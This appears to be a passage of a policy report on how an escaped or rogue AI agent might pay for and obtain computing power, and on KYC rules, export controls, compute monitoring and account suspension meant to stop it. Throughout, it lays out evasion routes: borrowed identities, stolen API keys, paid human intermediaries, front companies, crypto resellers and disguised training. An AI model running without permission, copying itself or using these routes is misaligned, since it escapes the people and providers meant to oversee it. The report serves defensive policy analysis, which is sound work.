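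Epoch's rate may not hold for searching code. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates that the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. Even at the slower rate, the search would cost $1,076 after a year and make a profit if half the takings were usable, as long as the flaws were still there. If competitors' cheaper searches reduced the takings as fast as the cost fell, the ratio would stay at 0.53.

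*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that falling inference costs will make attacks with low success rates profitable on a massive scale. It considers a skilled criminal who wants to make as much money as possible from many victims, rather than damage one, and who is limited mainly by human labour. A failed attempt hardly matters to this criminal, who can always try another victim.

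The argument is sound for attacks whose main cost is inference. For others, the break-even success rate is (*b* + *F*)/(*uV*), and cheaper tokens reduce only *b*. Suppose a ransomware attack requires $168 of inference and $439 of purchased access (the average price in early 2026), and a success leaves $132,000 after the operator's share. The attack breaks even at a success rate of 0.46% today and would break even at 0.34% if inference prices fell 13-fold. Free inference would lower the threshold only to 0.33%. An activity that brings in nothing, like the businesses in Bottleneck Labs' test, is unprofitable at any token price.

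## Identity checks at cloud and API providers

An agent with money still needs somebody to sell it computing power, and a know-your-customer (KYC) check could stop the sale. A business doing this check establishes who a customer is before serving them. Banks have long had to do this to catch money laundering and the financing of terrorism. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government extend the duty to companies that rent out AI chips. A few months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) detailed what cloud companies would have to do.

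### Where an AI would fail the check

The table combines the steps in the two proposals.

| Step | What the provider does | What happens to an AI with no legal identity |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Asks for a name, address, contact details and source of payment | It can fill in the form, but only with false or borrowed details |
| Verify | Compares the answers with documents or independent records | It has no passport and no entry in any register, so it fails |
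| Find the real owner | Identifies the people who own or control a customer that is a company | A company that an AI runs may still have a human owner on paper |
| Screen | Looks for the customer on lists of sanctioned people and companies | It passes unless it has borrowed a listed name |
| Keep records | Stores the details and the results of the check | It can continue, but investigators have a trail to follow |

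Identity verification is the step that should stop an AI acting on its own behalf. Without it, a sign-up form stops only honest agents, such as the one in Andon Labs' test that refused to enter a false date of birth.

The effectiveness of an identity check depends on the evidence the provider accepts. The Commerce proposal lets providers check identity with documents, other methods or both, as long as they can form a "reasonable belief" that they know who the customer is. A passport is stronger evidence than a working email address. A payment card falls between them because a bank has usually identified the cardholder.

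A real person who opens an account for an AI can submit genuine documents. The check then identifies someone whom the provider or the police can question, but it doesn't reveal that an AI is giving the orders. An AI that uses a stolen account or API key avoids the check because the owner has already passed it.

### The case for checking large customers

Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap in US export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips over the internet. They opposed a complete ban on such rentals because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

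The proposal would require full checks only for customers who use about as much computing power as was used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total use without looking at the customer's data. A provider would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would end access at 100% if the customer had not passed the check.

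Egan and Heim expected their scheme to be cheap because it would affect only a handful of projects. Orders large enough to be covered usually go through a sales team, which already has reason to check whether the customer can pay. Financial companies, which must check far more customers, spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in the United States in 2022. A rule covering everyone who rents a single server would lose much of the scheme's claimed cost advantage.

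The scheme was designed to catch unwanted customers training powerful models, and it did not cover inference. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. That sum would pay for about 300,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy network, or rent a server to run Kimi K3.1 Pro for 77 years. The threshold counts operations instead of dollars, and newer chips do more operations for the money, so the server would reach it in less than 77 years, but that would still take far longer than most harmful projects need.

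Egan and Heim discuss an autonomous AI only in a footnote. They imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power, perhaps to copy itself, and say providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. Their threshold would not trigger that check until the AI was already using an enormous amount of computing power.

They also suggest combining their scheme with a "light touch" identity check on all customers who rent computing infrastructure, which would matter more in this case. A 2021 presidential order had already called for such a check. Their list of warning signs, which includes money from an unclear source, would also be useful if providers applied it to small customers. A provider could require a customer to explain where the money came from or lose access, which would be hard for an agent funded by stolen cryptocurrency.

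### The US proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department proposed the lighter check. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains that the proposal would carry out the 2021 order and part of an October 2023 order on AI. The proposal covers US companies that offer "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage or networks on which customers run software of their choice. Free trials and small virtual servers count, and there is no minimum amount of computing power. An API that runs only the provider's own model seems to fall outside the definition, because the customer can't install anything.

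The full check is for foreign customers. A provider would first have to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is someone who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25% of it. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the country. If they are all US persons, the remaining duties wouldn't apply, though the provider would have to take reasonable care to confirm any claim to be a US person.

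The provider would collect foreign customers' contact details, their means and source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet address, and the IP addresses from which they use the account. It would have to verify their identity before opening the account and keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. Foreign companies that resell US cloud services would need a similar programme.

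Each provider would write its own procedures for customers it can't verify, setting out when to refuse them, when to allow restricted or closely monitored use while it keeps trying to verify them, and when to close the account. An agent that failed a check might therefore still get some computing power before the provider decides.

The proposal defines a customer as an individual or an organisation, and an individual as a natural person, so an AI could not legally be a customer in its own right. It has no separate test for whether a human is behind an application and relies on the ordinary identity check instead.

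A separate part of the proposal would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal defines training as any process by which a model learns from data. An agent that only ran an already trained model on a rented server would not trigger a report, however dangerous the model.

The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, more than a year after Commerce published it. President Trump had revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025, but the identity checks were based mainly on the 2021 order, which he had signed at the end of his first term. None of the 2026 measures described below puts the proposal into effect.

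### Export rules in 2026

US policy since then has focused on keeping advanced chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from renting chips to customers who could not legally import them.

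In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed export controls and added the year's first new KYC duty. It ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. To qualify, an exporter must certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users who are in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose parent company is based in one. The buyer must control its customers' use of the chips for inference as well as training. These conditions apply only to facilities that receive chips under such licences.

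In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to data centres in other countries. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule covers computing power for running models as well as training them, but exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

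According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official rating of chip speed, added up across a data centre or several linked ones. BIS's January rule covered chips in the H200's class, rated below 21,000, so it would take more than 570 of them to pass the limit. Eight chips would pass it only if each were rated above 1.5 million, over 70 times the ceiling for that class. An agent that rents one server therefore falls far below the limit, whoever owns it.

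Congress has considered giving BIS clearer powers over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. The bill, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's remote use of restricted technology if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, but it would not itself require cloud companies to check anyone's identity. In the debate, one supporter warned that foreign customers might use American chips to train "systems that evade human oversight", but nobody discussed such a system becoming a customer.

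The Office of Senator Dave McCormick had announced a Senate version the previous month in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). It was still a bill in late June 2026, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

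| US measure | Status | Whose identity it concerns | Would it affect an agent renting one server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Still a proposal in March 2025 | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Yes, unless it passed as American |
| Export licence conditions, January 2026 | In force | Remote users of H200-class chips licensed for China and Macau | Only at those facilities |
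| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House, still a bill in June 2026 | Foreign persons | Only if Commerce wrote a rule that covered it |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | In force | Companies based in or owned from Macau or arms-embargoed countries | No, it is far below the threshold |

### China, the EU and the UK

China has the broadest identity-check requirement. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain a user's real identity before providing network access, domain names or publishing services, and to refuse anyone who won't give it. Cloud companies in mainland China apply real-name checks to their customers. An agent could not rent a server there in its own name, though it could use Chinese open-weight models on servers elsewhere.

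In the EU, neither the AI Act nor NIS2, the main cybersecurity directive, imposes a general duty on cloud companies to verify their customers. The AI Act's obligations for powerful models fall on developers, and NIS2 requires identity checks for registering domain names but not for renting servers. The UK has been wary of new duties. Egan and Heim point out that its 2023 policy paper on AI warned against "unnecessary regulatory burdens" on those who deploy it.

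Payment rules may affect an agent in Europe more. Anti-money-laundering laws in the EU and the UK require cryptocurrency exchanges to identify their customers. An agent can hold cryptocurrency without an exchange, but it usually needs one to get pounds or euros for a provider that doesn't accept cryptocurrency.

### What AI developers ask of API customers

AI developers have introduced their own checks for customers who want their most capable models. In April 2025, OpenAI announced a "Verified Organization" status that customers would need for some advanced models and features on its API. Verification requires a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026, the company added a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which uses identity verification to decide who may use its models for sensitive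 security work.

Anthropic has concentrated on ownership. In September 2025, it barred companies from using its services if they are more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions, such as China, wherever they operate. The rule resembles the owner check in bank KYC, but it is meant to exclude companies under a foreign government's influence. An AI's front company could still pass if it had an acceptable owner on paper.

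A document check is a serious obstacle for an AI with no human helper. It also applies to purchases far below the computing threshold in the November 2026 export rule, so a customer who wants $168 of inference for a network attack has to pass the same check as one who wants $1 million.

A developer's identity check protects only that developer's own models. An agent that fails it can use an open-weight model from a hosting company with looser identity checks. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed ones, so the check may not set the agent back much. That gap can still matter a great deal for security work, as the progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy shows.

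Resellers that accept cryptocurrency, such as OpenRouter, may let buyers avoid a developer's identity check. A developer that sells through a reseller therefore has to require the same check there or withhold its most capable models.

### Is payment the easy step to block?

Researchers who study how an escaped AI might survive disagree about how hard it would be to stop it from buying computing power. One side argues that it would be hard to stop an AI from making money through crime, because there are many possible victims, but relatively easy to stop it from spending the money on computing power, because far fewer companies have large numbers of advanced chips. These researchers also think an AI that ran more copies of itself would be easier to notice and shut down.

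The other side answers that an effective block would have to cover ordinary eight-chip servers, which many legitimate businesses rent. Chips are spread around the world, many of them at small companies that do little or no checking, and people can act on an AI's behalf. If some countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. One participant in the debate reported renting three servers with eight H100s each in one week without any identity check. Spheron runs Kimi K3 on four such servers.

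That is one person's experience, and the customer was a human with an ordinary payment method. It is good evidence that some providers did not ask for identification, but it doesn't show how many would accept cryptocurrency from an AI.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Those who doubt that a block would work accept that governments could limit a rogue AI's size. They think the world could deny it most of the chip supply, and that it would struggle to compete with legitimate companies that have many more chips. They claim only that eliminating it completely would be difficult, even with a concerted effort.

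The value of identity checks therefore depends largely on how many servers an AI needs to be dangerous. Governments can keep it from growing very large mainly through checks at the companies that can supply hundreds or thousands of chips, but keeping it from running at all requires checks at nearly every company that rents out a suitable server, because the AI needs only one careless provider. The sceptics have the stronger case for an agent built on an open-weight model, since a single server with eight B300s can run Kimi K3.1 Pro and complete a few hundred long agent tasks a day.

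The case for blocking payment is stronger for a stolen closed model that needs several linked servers, because fewer companies can supply them and a large order is more likely to reach a salesperson. The order might still be no bigger than a typical start-up's.

### Gaps in coverage

Even if the Commerce proposal had become law, it would have left out much of the market. Most of its duties don't apply to American customers, and an AI that escaped from a US company could begin with an American's account or help. The proposal covers foreign resellers of US services, but not foreign companies that rent out their own chips abroad. The November 2026 export rule covers such companies only when they serve certain customers on a very large scale.

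The proposal covers small providers and lets them adapt the checks to their size and risks, but enforcement is a problem. The history of banking suggests that a legal duty changes little unless it is enforced. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A small cloud company that competes on price and convenience has even less reason than a bank to question a paying customer.

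Human intermediaries are the hardest gap to close because the person who passes the check is real. But they cost money, which lowers the agent's return on its spending. Suppose an account holder keeps a share *m* of every dollar that the agent hands over for computing power. If an activity has a return ratio of *R* without the intermediary, its new ratio is

*R*(1 − *m*),

and it stops paying for its own inference when *m* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*.

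Identity checks can make marginal activities unprofitable by forcing an agent to pay a human intermediary, but a very profitable crime could cover that expense. The smart-contract search by Xiao and colleagues had a return ratio of 1.06, so an intermediary who kept 6% of the revenue would eliminate the profit. At a ratio of 5, the lower estimate for ransomware, the intermediary could keep almost 80% and the activity would still cover its inference costs. The ransomware estimate assumes a success rate nobody has measured for an AI, but the difference between the two ratios is large enough to matter.

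The intermediary could also take all the money or report the agent. An agent with no legal identity can't sue, and it may not be able to open another account quickly. It would have to pay the intermediary enough to make continuing the arrangement more attractive than stealing the money once, which gives the intermediary some of the power over the agent that a human sponsor would have.

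## Monitoring how computing power is used

A provider checks a customer's identity mainly at sign-up, but it can watch how the customer uses computing power as long as the account is open. Monitoring might therefore catch an AI that signed up with a human's documents or took over someone else's account. How much a provider can notice depends on what it sells.

### What each party can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines what companies that rent out chips know about their customers, drawing on privacy policies and interviews with providers. The table adds API providers and hardware sellers for comparison.

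| Party | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Which chips a customer rents and for how long, power use, network traffic, and sometimes how busy each chip is | The customer's code, data and text |
| API provider | All the text that goes into and comes out of the model, and the account's spending | What the customer does with the answers elsewhere |
| Hardware seller | The buyer and the order | Almost everything after the sale |

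Billing records are a cloud provider's most reliable evidence, because a customer can hardly hide how many chips it rents. Customers can alter their patterns of power use and traffic, though this would probably slow their work.

None of this reveals much about a customer's purpose. A provider might notice someone loading 1.56 TB of files onto eight B300s, which would suggest they are running Kimi K3.1 Pro, but any company that hosts the model does the same.

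### Thresholds based on training

Most rules and proposals about computing power count the operations that go into training a model. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The reasoning is that new and dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the models with the most training, and that few companies can afford such runs. MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴.

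Toby Ord warned that inference could undermine such thresholds. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested this warning in an August 2026 MIRI fellowship analysis, which is also the source of the exchange rate between training and inference cited earlier.

A developer could evade a threshold by training a model just below it and letting the model work longer to make up the difference. The analysis found that this works only up to a point, because extra inference brings diminishing returns. But newer models could usually benefit from more tokens before levelling off, so the advantage from extra inference may grow.

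Ord's other worry is a cycle in which inference improves training. A model works for a long time on hard problems, its best answers become training data, and a new model of similar size learns to produce such answers with less computation. The analysis found that the conditions for this cycle exist. Inference is getting cheaper, and each year developers make models about 42% smaller relative to the size that would make the best use of their training budget, which makes them cheaper to run. But public data can't show whether any company has succeeded in running the cycle.

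Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives a related reason to distrust a single compute total. OpenAI's o1 far outperformed GPT-4o on science and mathematics after extra training in reasoning that probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's original training compute. Using the same amount of compute to extend ordinary training would have achieved almost nothing.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain useful but need regular adjustment. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that inference has already made training irrelevant, but too limited to show how fast the thresholds are becoming less useful. The results are sparse, come mostly from science and mathematics, and leave out repeated attempts at the same problem.

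These thresholds affect an autonomous actor mainly through which models exist for it to run. An actor that uses a finished model does no training, so it never reaches a training threshold.

### How far one run is from a reporting duty

Even a rule that counted inference would miss most harmful runs if it kept the same threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. That is 130 million chip-hours, or about $508 million at the November median rent.

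By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network cost $168. Reaching the reporting threshold would cost about 3 million times as much. A thousand runs at the median cost would total $168,000, and reaching the threshold would still cost about 3,000 times as much as that.

Counting operations gives a similar answer. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) puts training at about six operations per parameter for each token. Inference needs only the two of those six that produce an output. A 100-million-token run, the size AISI used on The Last Ones, would therefore take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations on a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters. Caching would lower this figure, and processing long texts would raise it.

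The table compares that run with several thresholds, including a proposed US cutoff of 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former Trump administration AI adviser, criticised the proposal in November for the costs it could impose on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that leading models take roughly 10²⁷ operations.

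| Threshold in operations | Purpose | One run falls short by | A thousand runs fall short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | US reporting duty, 2023–2025 | 6.7 orders of magnitude | 3.7 orders of magnitude |
| 10²⁵ | Proposed US safety cutoff | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban in MIRI's proposal | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 10²² | Approval and oversight in MIRI's proposal | 2.7 | Over the line, by a factor of two |

A threshold low enough to catch a thousand runs would also catch many ordinary customers. A start-up that rented eight H100s for five months could use that many operations. Sacks's objection to 10²⁵ would be much stronger against a limit several hundred times lower.

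Regulators could instead count machines. The agreement described in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered. That would cover the 32 H100s that can run Kimi K3, and probably a server with eight B300s, each of which is more than twice as fast as an H100. It would not cover the one or two chips that ran the Qwen models in Palisade's replication tests. The agreement would also allow inference, so an agent running on a registered server might not violate it.

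### Telling training from inference

A rule that restricts training but allows inference works only if an inspector can tell the two apart. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it during inference. Large training runs also alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly.

Researchers have tried to detect these differences at several distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that measures the power use of a whole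 data centre. The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is trained only on a customer's declared, permitted work, and raises an alarm when the current departs from that work's pattern.

| Source | Main result | Against the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
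| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected within a day |

Disguising training also makes it less efficient. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the one disguise that defeated their detector required 93% to 267% more computing power to train an equally good model.

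These figures are less reassuring for a company with thousands of customers. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. If that rate applied to whole jobs, a cloud provider running 10,000 jobs, ten of them hidden training, would get about 306 false alarms along with the ten real ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high when each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

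A chip's own readings are useful only if nobody can forge them. A cloud company can protect the readings from a customer who rents its machines, but an actor that owned its hardware could falsify them. An external probe avoids this problem, but someone needs access to the building to install it.

For this report's question, the greatest limitation of these methods is that they treat inference as permitted, and an autonomous actor mostly does inference. They might expose an actor that retrained its model. None of them tries to distinguish a harmful agent from a harmless one, and there is little reason to expect their power use to differ clearly when both agents run the same model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute, and warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart.

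### Linking jobs that belong together

A developer could try to stay below a threshold by splitting one training run across several accounts or providers. To detect this, Seferis and Fist propose that each provider record a job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines, and mark the job as possible training if any of these is high. Providers or a regulator would then add up one customer's jobs that ran in sequence, along with simultaneous jobs that exchanged large amounts of data.

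They argue that splitting a training run doesn't reduce the total work and that disguising it can only add activity, but they give no measured accuracy. The method relies on fewer than ten companies being able to host frontier training, on those companies sharing reports, and on identity checks good enough to show which accounts belong to the same customer. It could fail if developers learn to train a large model in separate parts that exchange almost no data.

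A group of agents already works in roughly that way, since each copy can do a complete job on its own server and send the others only short messages. Seferis and Fist suggest looking at jobs above 10²⁴ operations, but it would take about 48,000 runs the size of the earlier example to reach that total.

### How API providers restrict accounts

API providers can judge what a customer is doing because they can read the requests. In September 2026, OpenAI described how it does this for Astra. It gives accounts it considers higher risk a model that refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests, and it monitors these accounts for abuse spread across several conversations. Separate classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If they raise an alarm, a person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

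Monitoring accounts matters because models don't refuse every harmful request. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyber abuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. A provider that notices the first few attempts can close the account before the eighth.

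Stolen keys are harder to spot when the thief's use resembles the owner's, as in the three-week theft from METR. None of these safeguards works on a model that the provider doesn't run. A company that hosts open-weight models can read its customers' requests if it chooses to, but if an actor runs open or stolen weights on a rented server, the only company left to monitor it is the cloud provider, which can't see the text.

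*Governing Through the Cloud* considers almost exactly this case. It rates closing a customer's account as "highly feasible", but says providers can't currently block a particular model, such as one behaving like a computer worm, without looking at the customer's code or data. Special hardware might eventually let customers prove which model they are running without revealing anything else. But to stop an autonomous actor, a provider would have to demand that proof from every customer, including companies with good reasons to run a model no regulator has approved.

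### Proposals aimed at the actor itself

Some researchers want agents to carry identification. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes a separate identifier for each running instance of an AI system, which others could use to look up information about it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that agents show identifiers to the services they use, so investigators can link an action to the agent's user and developer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes adding certificates about an agent's behaviour and a link to a legally responsible person or company. To protect privacy, the system could reveal the name only to authorised parties, or confirm only that a real person is responsible.

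A rogue agent has no reason to identify itself and could pose as a human. Identification would therefore constrain it only if services turned away anyone who wasn't a registered agent or a verified person. If every website did this, people would lose much of their anonymity online, and those without acceptable documents could lose access.

*IDs for AI Systems* finds the strongest case for IDs where agents make payments or contact people, which is also where an autonomous actor would earn its income. The businesses in Andon Labs' test depended on adverts for every sale, so checks by a few advertising and payment companies could matter a great deal. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says it is too early to tell whether agent identification will work at scale, and *AI Identity* (2026) finds no technical standard that covers the whole process of delegating authority to an agent.

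Sharing information about incidents needs less new technology. Cloud companies already exchange records to prevent fraud, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. But US law does not require them to share information about their customers' identities with the government, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on how competitors can share warnings without breaking antitrust law. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Reporting an incident to a state government does not by itself warn the next cloud company where a suspended customer tries to sign up.

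AI companies could also log every workload on their own computers, including inference, and record the user, the model and the chip-hours. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes such logs to verify a slowdown in AI research, but they could also help expose agents running without permission. Dean and Larsen think strong audits could limit the error to about 6%. In a company with 100,000 chips, that error could hide 6,000 chips, far more than a small group of rogue agents would need.

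Faster suspension has the clearest benefit. Thieves used METR's key for three weeks, and cutting them off after one day would have prevented about 95% of the loss. Faster suspension would also give an agent less time to earn money or copy itself elsewhere.

But acting quickly leaves less time to check for mistakes. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to security. If providers shared their suspicions and acted on them automatically, one mistake could cut a business off from every provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests milder measures, such as slowing an account or limiting what it can run, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. A real business could then explain its activity to the provider's staff, but an AI would need a human willing to vouch for it.
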